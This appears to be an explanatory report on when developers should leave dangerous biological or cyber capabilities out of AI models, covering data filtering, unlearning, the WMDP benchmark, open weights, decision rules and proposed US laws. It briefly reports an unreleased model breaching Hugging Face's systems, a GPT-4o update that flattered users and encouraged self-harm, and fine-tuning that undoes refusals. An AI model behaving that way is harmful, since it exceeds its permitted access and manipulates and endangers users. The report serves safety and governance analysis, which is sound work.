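# Deciding When an AI Model Should Not Be Trained to Have a Capability

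## What it means to leave a capability out of a model

Leaving a capability out of an AI model means building it so that it cannot do a particular thing, even for a user who asks skilfully. Developers consider this mostly for abilities that could contribute to very large harms, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to let the model acquire the ability and then restrict its use by training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous exchanges, and checking who the users are.

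The choice arises when a developer expects its next model to be able to help with something dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. These developers faced the choice late, adding safeguards to models that already had whatever dangerous abilities they had acquired. A developer that wants a model to lack such an ability usually has to decide earlier, sometimes before training begins, because of how models acquire abilities.

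### Where a model's abilities come from

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model that becomes good at predicting virology papers learns some virology, even though nobody planned which subjects to teach it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

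Developers then run a shorter stage called midtraining or annealing. They switch from general web text to a smaller, selected mixture with more code, science and worked reasoning, and gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to the model towards zero, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes. Midtraining has no standard definition. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) is any phase between pretraining and post-training whose data is more specialised than pretraining data and more plentiful than post-training data.

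Post-training shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For mathematics or code, a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published every stage, illustrates the relative sizes of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and 50 to 100 billion of training on long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, including a day and a half for midtraining. Post-training took about nine days. The stages also overlap. The Olmo team included instructions and reasoning traces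 in the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so a skill that appears at the end may have started to develop earlier.

Pretraining uses most of the tokens, but later stages also affect what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A model probably learns facts about a pathogen mostly in pretraining, but its ability to do a long task, such as finding a flaw in a program and building a working attack on it, may depend much more on the later stages.

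Developers already choose their data at every one of these points. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the practice from pretraining mixtures through to reinforcement learning, and defines an example as high-quality if spending training budget on it improves the model at what the developer is aiming for. Developers can leave a subject out by using the same controls to exclude data that would improve the model at it.

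A developer has fewer chances to leave a capability out as training proceeds, though. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists as a drawback of removing data that it works only before the model trains on them. After pretraining, a developer can still keep a subject out of the midtraining mixture, and after midtraining it can still decline to train the model on particular tasks. After that, it can only try to remove capabilities the model already has. Errors at the start are also the most expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that its filtering failed until the end of a long run, and may then have to retrain from scratch.

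### Knowledge, practice and refusal

A model that doesn't help with a dangerous task may lack the facts, lack the skill, or have both and refuse. A user who asks only once would have trouble telling these cases apart.

Withholding knowledge means keeping facts and procedures out of what the model learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. They removed documents on the subject from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The resulting models contain little of that knowledge, but they can still use a paper that someone pastes into the conversation.

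Withholding practice means not training the model to perform a task, even though it may know the background well. For example, a model trained on textbooks can explain how attackers exploit errors in a program's handling of memory without being good at writing a working attack. A developer that uses reinforcement learning to teach programming could reward the model for repairing such errors and include no tasks that reward exploiting them, though some skill at repair may carry over to attack. Anthropic may have done something similar with its model Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, but this could equally describe filtering or unlearning.

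Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its ability to fulfill them. A June 2025 report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a standard example in which the developer fine-tunes the model on conversations that answer a request for bomb-making instructions with a refusal. This teaches the model when to use an ability. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the model's decision depends on how legitimate the request seems, and the evidence for that comes from the user, who can make it up. Someone who can fine-tune the model has an even easier option, because a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusals.

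A capability is something a model can do when someone asks it well, whether or not it normally does it. A tendency is something the model is inclined to do, such as insult, flatter or comply. Refusal training changes a tendency, while withholding knowledge or practice aims to prevent the model from gaining the capability at all. Withholding can fail because the model may infer what was left out from related material still in its training data. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the limits of filtering.

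### The options, from earliest to latest

A developer that expects a model to develop a dangerous ability has roughly six options, listed here in the order in which the developer would have to act.

1. Do not build the model. The developer cancels the training run or halts it. Some companies' safety frameworks provide for this: in the versions current in 2025, OpenAI's called for a halt to further development at its "Critical" level until safeguards met the required standard, and Meta's called for development to stop.
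2. Filter the data. Before training, the developer removes material on the subject, using lists of keywords or a classifier, which is a small model that scores each document. The aim is never learning: a model that was not taught the subject in the first place.
3. Skip the relevant task training. The model may meet the subject in its pretraining text, but the developer leaves the dangerous task itself out of the later stages.
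4. Store the ability in a removable part. The developer trains on everything, but steers what the model learns about the subject into a marked-off portion of the weights that it can later delete or switch off. One training run can then supply a model with the ability and a model without it.
5. Unlearn it. The developer trains the finished model further so that it loses knowledge it already has.
6. Guard access to it. The model keeps the ability and the developer controls its use, through refusal training, automatic screening of requests and answers, identity checks, or a fuller version for approved users only.

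The early options require foresight, because the developer gives up a capability before it can test what the model would have been able to do. With the late options, the developer can test first, but the capability is in the weights while it decides. Unlearning doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it comes after testing but is meant to leave the model without the capability.

In practice, developers have favoured the measures towards the end of the list. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that its field relied more heavily on measures applied after deployment, because developers could implement and assess them more reliably. Similarly, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) maps five current practices, of which only data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. The other four are post-training techniques, monitoring, access control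 and evaluations before deployment.

A developer can use more than one of these options. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the last two by serving an unlearned model to the general public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. The developer then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend, much as a bank does.

### What to remove and what to keep

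Any method short of not building the model needs a boundary. The forget domain is the subject on which the developer wants the model to be poor, and the retain domain covers the subjects on which it wants the model to stay good. The terms come from unlearning, where they correspond to actual collections of text. Li and colleagues assembled a forget set for biology from research papers and one for cybersecurity from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their training procedure then minimises a sum of two penalties:

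L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term is large when the model's internal response to the forget text is still that of an expert. The second is large when its response to ordinary text has drifted from that of the original model. The number α sets how much weight the developer gives the second term relative to the first. Whoever sets a filter makes the same trade-off without a formula, because a stricter filter removes more of the forget domain but also more harmless text.

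Deciding what to leave out is hard because dangerous knowledge is closely related to useful knowledge. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. Yellow is knowledge between general and directly dangerous, including expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. Red is directly dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox or the means to attack a power grid. They propose removing yellow knowledge to get rid of red, while keeping as much green as possible. However, many legitimate virologists and security engineers use yellow knowledge in their work. For chemistry, the team built a test but did not try to remove any knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

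Researchers face the same difficulty when they check what a model has kept. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, to measure knowledge of harmless biology. They left out MMLU's virology questions because those overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove.

Most of this research measures knowledge in the forget domain with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test that Li and colleagues introduced. Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would give that knowledge to anyone who downloaded it, so WMDP's questions test the yellow level, which covers precursors to the dangerous knowledge, topics related to it, and components of it. One biology question, for example, is about which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is ordinary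 knowledge in gene therapy.

The test has 4,157 questions by its makers' count: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Building the test cost more than $200,000. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%, and a model should score close to that if its developer has successfully withheld the subject from it.

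A model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. A model that does well has the facts but may be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on other abilities that WMDP does not test, such as interpreting images or using tools. WMDP can therefore help show whether knowledge has been left out of a model, but it provides little evidence about whether practical ability has. Models can also gain points by guessing, because the questions are multiple choice.

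### Open and closed weights

How much this matters depends on who will hold the weights. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, add a filter, or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the earlier version after people outside the company found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

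With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, which had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have, and it can't see what they do with them. Users can also trivially switch off any filters that OpenAI ships with the weights.

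Most of the sixth option is therefore lost once the developer releases the weights. The released model still has its refusal training, but users can undo it. A removable part protects nobody unless the developer deletes it before publishing. The developer can still ensure the weights lack the ability, but this offers only partial protection, because a user with enough data and computing power can teach the model the subject again. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make doing so sufficiently onerous.

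The relevant measure is how much computing, money and data someone would need to restore what the developer withheld. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data would be the bottleneck. An attacker equipped to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands for little more money, but assembling good text on a dangerous subject takes expertise, and they guess that it might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

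A closed-weight developer has less need to leave a capability out of a model because it has other defences. But those defences sometimes fail, and a user who talks a model out of refusing gains little if the model does not know the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer can still give trusted users the missing knowledge by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use material only when it is working for them. This requires the developer to control both the model and the database.

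## Rules proposed for deciding when not to train a capability

Companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed several rules that bear on which capabilities a developer should leave out of a model. They disagree about whether the developer should look at the model's test results, the probability of a disaster, the contents of the training data, or who will hold the weights. Most of them were asking when a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without better safeguards. Leaving a capability out is only one such safeguard, so their rules need some adapting.

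### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are the rule AI companies use most. The developer names a level of ability in advance, tests its models against it, and commits to having certain safeguards in place once a model reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

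OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI can train such a model but commits not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, so reaching it can delay training itself.

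Something close to this happened in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A different unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It also isolated its research computers more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which took up roughly 20% of the computing that it monitored.

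All of these measures guard a capability the model keeps. OpenAI's account doesn't mention trying to make Astra worse at cyberattacks, and the company has since released models in the Astra line. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

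Anthropic has moved away from automatic triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it can still pause development when the policy does not require it. The policy now relies on published safety goals and on reports that quantify the risk from Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps that structure and provides for external review of the reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

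One problem with using a capability threshold to decide what not to train is that the developer measures the ability in a model that already has it, when it is too late to filter the training data. To act earlier, the developer would have to forecast that the model will cross the threshold. The company that sets the threshold can also change it. When a model does cross the threshold, the developer learns only that the model needs better safeguards, and still has to decide whether withholding the ability should be one of them.

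### Risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a proxy for harm, which is what people actually care about. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose stating the acceptable harm directly with a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, a developer might require that its system raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by no more than a certain number of percentage points.

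Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Regulators use their judgement between these two figures.

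A developer could use such a limit directly, by estimating the risk from a planned model and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for this to settle decisions. They prefer an indirect use, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to the harm.
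3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and test models against it.

This would give capability thresholds a justification that they often lack. It would also make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing how much money the model could make. However, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate of the risk, and someone still has to choose the limit. Whoever does so must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for this role.

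Koessler and colleagues also distinguish both kinds of threshold from compute thresholds, which count the computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. A developer knows this number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger and isn't tied to any particular subject. They would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

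Governments and companies have endorsed the idea of a limit on acceptable risk but have not said where it lies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies may define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so a company can keep the commitment without publishing a probability.

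### Criteria for a good tripwire

If a developer is going to rely on capability thresholds, it needs some way to choose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers criteria. A tripwire is an ability that triggers a commitment made in advance: if a model has it, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. Karnofsky wants a tripwire to meet five conditions:

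1. There is a plausible account of how a widely deployed model with the ability would put society at risk, beyond the risks it already faces.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could take difficult measures. If cheap ones are enough, the developer should just adopt them.
3. Without those measures, the potential damage is very high: a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
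4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run in practice.
5. The ability might emerge relatively soon.

For biological weapons, a limit eval might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. This is far more demanding than a multiple-choice test such as WMDP. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability, but Karnofsky argues that developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has it, because no harder test is practical.

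The damage condition rules out many capabilities, because society can respond to a threat. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that might be very useful to fraudsters. After early incidents, banks would spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and could reduce the damage before it became too large. His proposed tripwires include the abilities to advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, to greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws, and to automate AI research.

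These conditions are a good way to decide which abilities deserve serious attention, but they help less in deciding what to do about them. Karnofsky's examples of difficult protections are making a deployed model reliably refuse, securing its weights against theft, and guarding against a model that seeks power on its own. Withholding the ability could replace some of these protections, but a model can meet all five conditions even when withholding would be useless or sacrifice too much. There was also little evidence on damage. Karnofsky notes that, as of December 2024, none of the work behind the proposed tripwires had produced an in-depth public report.

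### Narrow information with little legitimate use

The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training*, written by someone with a background in cybersecurity, proposes excluding information from training data if it creates serious risk, is narrow and self-contained, and most legitimate users do not need it. A developer can apply this rule before training without predicting how capable the model will be, because the developer only has to know what a body of text is about and who uses it.

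The author's examples come from cybersecurity: records of specific software flaws, methods of exploiting them, and the tools attackers use. The author argues that a small classifier could find most of this text. It would not need to catch everything, because models learn slowly from examples and would learn little from the few documents it missed. People who need the knowledge, such as professional security testers, could train their own narrow models.

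A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, which some users would deploy without checking, allowing attackers to take over their machines. Even if the model warned about its own ignorance, that might not help, because people in a hurry would ignore the warning. The author convinced the commenter that writing safe code and attacking systems take different knowledge. Programmers need to know common mistakes and how to avoid them, so the developer should keep that material. Programmers don't need to know how to defeat the protections built into operating systems and compilers (the programs that turn code into something a computer can run), because those protections work without the programmer doing anything.

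The reply is a reasonable argument for a careful boundary, but it concerns people who write ordinary software. People who defend systems need more, including much of the "yellow" knowledge that Li and colleagues proposed removing. Someone also has to check whether a capability is "narrow" and has "little legitimate use." In cybersecurity, the second claim has become much harder to believe now that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. The rule probably works better for a small part of biology, such as methods for making a particular pathogen more lethal, although the author claims no expertise there.

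### Net benefit

A developer could instead add up what withholding gains and loses. Karnofsky states the principle in discussing damage: protections should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, and the cost includes delaying or restricting beneficial uses. Applied to withholding, this means leaving the ability out when

p × S × (1 − g) × s > B

Here p is the amount the capability would add to the yearly probability of a catastrophe if there were no safeguards, and S is the damage from that catastrophe. g is the share of the risk that other safeguards remove, and s is the share of the remaining risk that withholding the capability removes. B is the yearly value of the legitimate uses lost. The cost of filtering belongs on the same side as B.

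This is the only rule here that includes a number for the lost uses. Someone who thinks it matters that a researcher's vaccine work would be blocked can enter a value for that loss and see whether it changes the answer. Under the formula, a terrible danger is not enough to justify withholding, since s might be close to zero if users can easily restore the capability.

For most of these catastrophes, nobody can estimate the probability p to anywhere near a factor of ten. Small changes in the estimate can reverse the decision, and the person making it may prefer one answer. The rule also converts a certain loss to researchers and a tiny chance of mass death into money, as if the two were interchangeable. The developer gets much of the revenue from keeping the capability, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not its customers.

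### Irreversibility

The main argument for a rule about irreversibility is that a developer can't recall the weights of an open-weight model after publishing them. Under this rule, a developer should not train a model to have a capability if no safeguard added later would contain the damage.

The input is much easier to get than a probability, because the developer has to know only who will hold the weights and what it could still do if its decision turned out to be wrong. A developer that leaves out too much can often teach the model the subject later or release a fuller model next year, but it cannot undo publishing too much.

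Taken alone, though, the rule would cover every published ability, even writing poetry, because none can be taken back. It therefore also needs a test for severity of harm. Withholding an ability only raises the recovery cost, which is what someone would have to spend to restore it, so the developer has to judge whether that cost will stay high enough for the life of the model.

Closed weights are only partly an exception, because somebody may steal them. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared include measures to protect weights from unauthorised access. A developer that doubts its security should treat its model's most dangerous capabilities as if the weights might one day become public.

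### Flat prohibitions

The simplest rule is to name a capability and forbid it. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed several such red lines in a 2024 statement from Beijing. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Another was that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

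A prohibition needs no estimate of benefits, and a company can't argue for an exception because a particular model would be profitable. It also gives outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to. But the line about weapons includes the word "substantially", so someone still has to choose a threshold for which test results count as a substantial increase. A prohibition can also become wrong as circumstances change. A ban on finding software flaws automatically would have seemed to sacrifice little in 2023, but would now deprive defenders of one of their main tools.

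### "Others will train it anyway"

Anthropic has already changed its policy because of this objection. One of its executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

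The objection is strong against a pause, because a company that stops training falls behind at everything, but it is weaker against leaving out one subject. A model that knows little about enhancing pathogens can still compete at programming, law and most of biology, so its developer gives up only a small part of the market. *On excluding dangerous information from training* makes the similar point that if developers lose little by excluding information, even those who care less about safety might do it once it becomes normal practice. This reasoning doesn't apply to cyber skills, because customers pay for them.

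The net-benefit rule and some risk thresholds count the danger that a model adds, which is smaller once a rival has released something similar. Each developer can then correctly conclude that its own model adds little danger, even though the models together add a lot. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so new models from rivals do not make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic's earlier policy measured the increase in risk against what people could find in search engines and textbooks, which had a similar effect because it left out other AI models.

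How much a release irreversibly changes depends heavily on whether it comes first, since the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability gives it to everyone and the tenth adds little. The natural way to extend a flat prohibition to other developers is to make it law, but a law would bind only developers in that country. Even when others will eventually train the capability, delaying it may be worthwhile. The forum post expresses the hope that a delay would give safety researchers time to catch up.

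### "Defenders need it too"

In cybersecurity, the same search for a flaw can lead to a repair or an attack. OpenAI expects models to soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. Withholding the skill of finding flaws from every model would leave defenders worse off against attackers who got it elsewhere.

Biology looks different because vaccine developers need a lot of virology, but few of them seem to need a model that can guide an untrained person through making a weapon. Defence is also slower, since a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture, while a software company can send out a repair in days.

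Developers can answer the objection by giving defenders a separate version. This could be a narrow model, as suggested in the forum post, or the original model for approved users, as Li and colleagues proposed. But small organisations may not pass the identity checks, and the arrangement works badly for open weights because one approved user could share their copy.

Capability thresholds handle the objection that defenders need the capability too fairly well, because the developer can keep the capability and guard it. The tripwire criteria account for defenders by considering how much damage would remain after society responds, and the net-benefit rule includes defenders' losses in B. A risk threshold can also account for defence if the risk estimate reflects that attacks are less likely to succeed when defenders have better tools. Under the irreversibility rule, a developer of open weights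 withholds the capability from defenders who may have no other way to get it. A flat prohibition handles the objection worst unless it has exceptions, and the capability could leak through each exception.

### "A general model will acquire it regardless"

According to the forum post, a model that had not read about attacks could attack systems only if it learned the subject while working, perhaps from the internet, or was strong enough to work it out alone. The post predicts that both would come later than other dangers, so excluding the information would gain time. One commenter still worried that the proposal would distract people from an AI smart enough to learn hacking from scratch.

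That time seems to have run out for cybersecurity. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed large advances in both agentic coding (writing software over many steps with little supervision) and cybersecurity, as one would expect if skill at one carries over to the other. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No filter could have removed documents describing those weaknesses, because the discovery was new.

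The objection is less persuasive when an ability depends on facts learned through experiments. Even a model with good general reasoning can't easily deduce which laboratory procedure works for a given organism, though it could look up the answer if someone has published it. In such cases, filtering might still work for some time, especially if the user is a novice who doesn't know which papers to supply.

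This most weakens the rule about narrow information, because a developer can remove every listed document and still end up with a model that has the ability. It has less effect on capability thresholds, risk thresholds, and tripwires with a good limit eval, because under those rules the developer tests or assesses the model it actually built. In the net-benefit sum, s falls. Under the irreversibility rule, the developer may have to keep the weights closed. A flat prohibition becomes extremely demanding, since the only way to comply may be not to build a general model of that strength.

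### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer expects its next model to be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Every number here is invented.

- A catastrophe would cause $500 billion of damage (S).
- If nobody guarded the ability, it would add 0.1% to the yearly probability of that catastrophe (p).
- Withholding would remove 60% of the danger (s).
- The legitimate uses lost would be worth $200 million a year (B), out of $20 billion a year for the whole model.
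- With closed weights, refusals, monitoring and identity checks would remove 80% of the danger (g). With open weights they would remove none of it.
- The developer's risk threshold allows an added probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year for any event costing more than $100 billion.

Without safeguards, the capability adds 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million, of expected damage a year. If the weights are closed, safeguards cut this to $100 million. Withholding the capability would then save another $60 million, less than the $200 million cost of withholding it. If the weights are open, withholding it would save $300 million, so it is worth doing.

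The risk threshold is stricter. In the closed model, safeguards reduce the added probability from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which is still too high. Withholding the ability as well reduces it to 0.8 in 10,000, just under the limit. In the open model, withholding the ability leaves an added probability of 4 in 10,000, so the developer should not publish the weights even without the ability.

| Rule | Closed weights | Open weights |
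| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | Train, then deploy with safeguards | Do not publish with the ability |
| Risk threshold | Do not train the ability | Do not publish, even without the ability |
| Tripwire criteria | Train, then deploy with safeguards | Do not publish with the ability |
| Narrow information | Do not train the ability | Do not train the ability |
| Net benefit | Train and guard | Do not train the ability |
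| Irreversibility | Train and guard | Do not train the ability |
| Flat prohibition | Do not train the ability | Do not train the ability |

Some of these answers need further assumptions. The capability threshold and the tripwire criteria permit the closed model only if the developer considers an 80% reduction in danger sufficient. The tripwire applies only if a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as nontrivial. Under the narrow-information rule, $200 million counts as little legitimate use because it is 1% of the model's value, but the same sum determines the result of the net-benefit calculation for the closed model.

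The net-benefit answer for open weights is also sensitive to the estimates. If the true probability is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, perhaps because a rival has already published a similar model, withholding saves only $150 million and the developer should train the ability. The developer should also train it if users can restore the ability so easily that withholding removes only 30% of the danger. With the other numbers fixed, withholding has to remove more than 40% of the danger to be worthwhile.

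An error in the other direction shows why someone might want a separate rule about irreversibility. If the true probability is 1%, the expected damage from the open model is $5 billion a year for as long as people use the copies. The developer of a closed model could withdraw the ability after noticing the mistake. Waiting a year to find out would have cost $200 million in lost uses.

### Proposed laws

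Current law mostly lets companies decide when not to train a capability. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to define risk tiers by capability. In the United States, several proposals made in 2026 would give the government more power, but none had become law by December 5, 2026.

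The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating what developers train. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, effectively letting it ban fully automated AI research. Training data is arguably an input to development, so CAISI might also be able to order companies to leave certain material out, but Hashim and colleagues do not discuss that reading.

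The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger protections. The three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published the outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, so the bill is at an early stage.

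The other proposals act mainly on finished models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer might leave out capabilities that would prevent approval, but that would be its own decision. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, though it too would let the government block dangerous models. The July version would have limited what states could require and carried penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The revised version does not override stronger state laws.

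The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The act would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

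Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own, which leaked in October. It included something like a risk threshold, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

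The White House has set a deadline of December 31 for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, under voluntary commitments that do not forbid any capability. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the limits on capability growth would probably not apply until the middle of 2028.

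## Forecasting the danger before training starts

A developer that wants to filter a subject out of the pretraining data has to decide before it has a model to test, so it must forecast what the model could do if trained on all the data. That takes three predictions: how well the model will predict text, how it will score on tests of the dangerous subject, and how much a model with those scores would help someone who means harm. The first prediction is fairly reliable, the second is reliable for some tests, and the third is mostly judgement.

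### From size and data to loss

Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The developer then repeats this for every token in a body of text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

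Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, by Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses the standard formula:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that comes from the model being too small. A sets how large this loss is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for the loss that comes from having too little data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. To find the five constants, a developer trains a series of small models and fits the formula to their losses.

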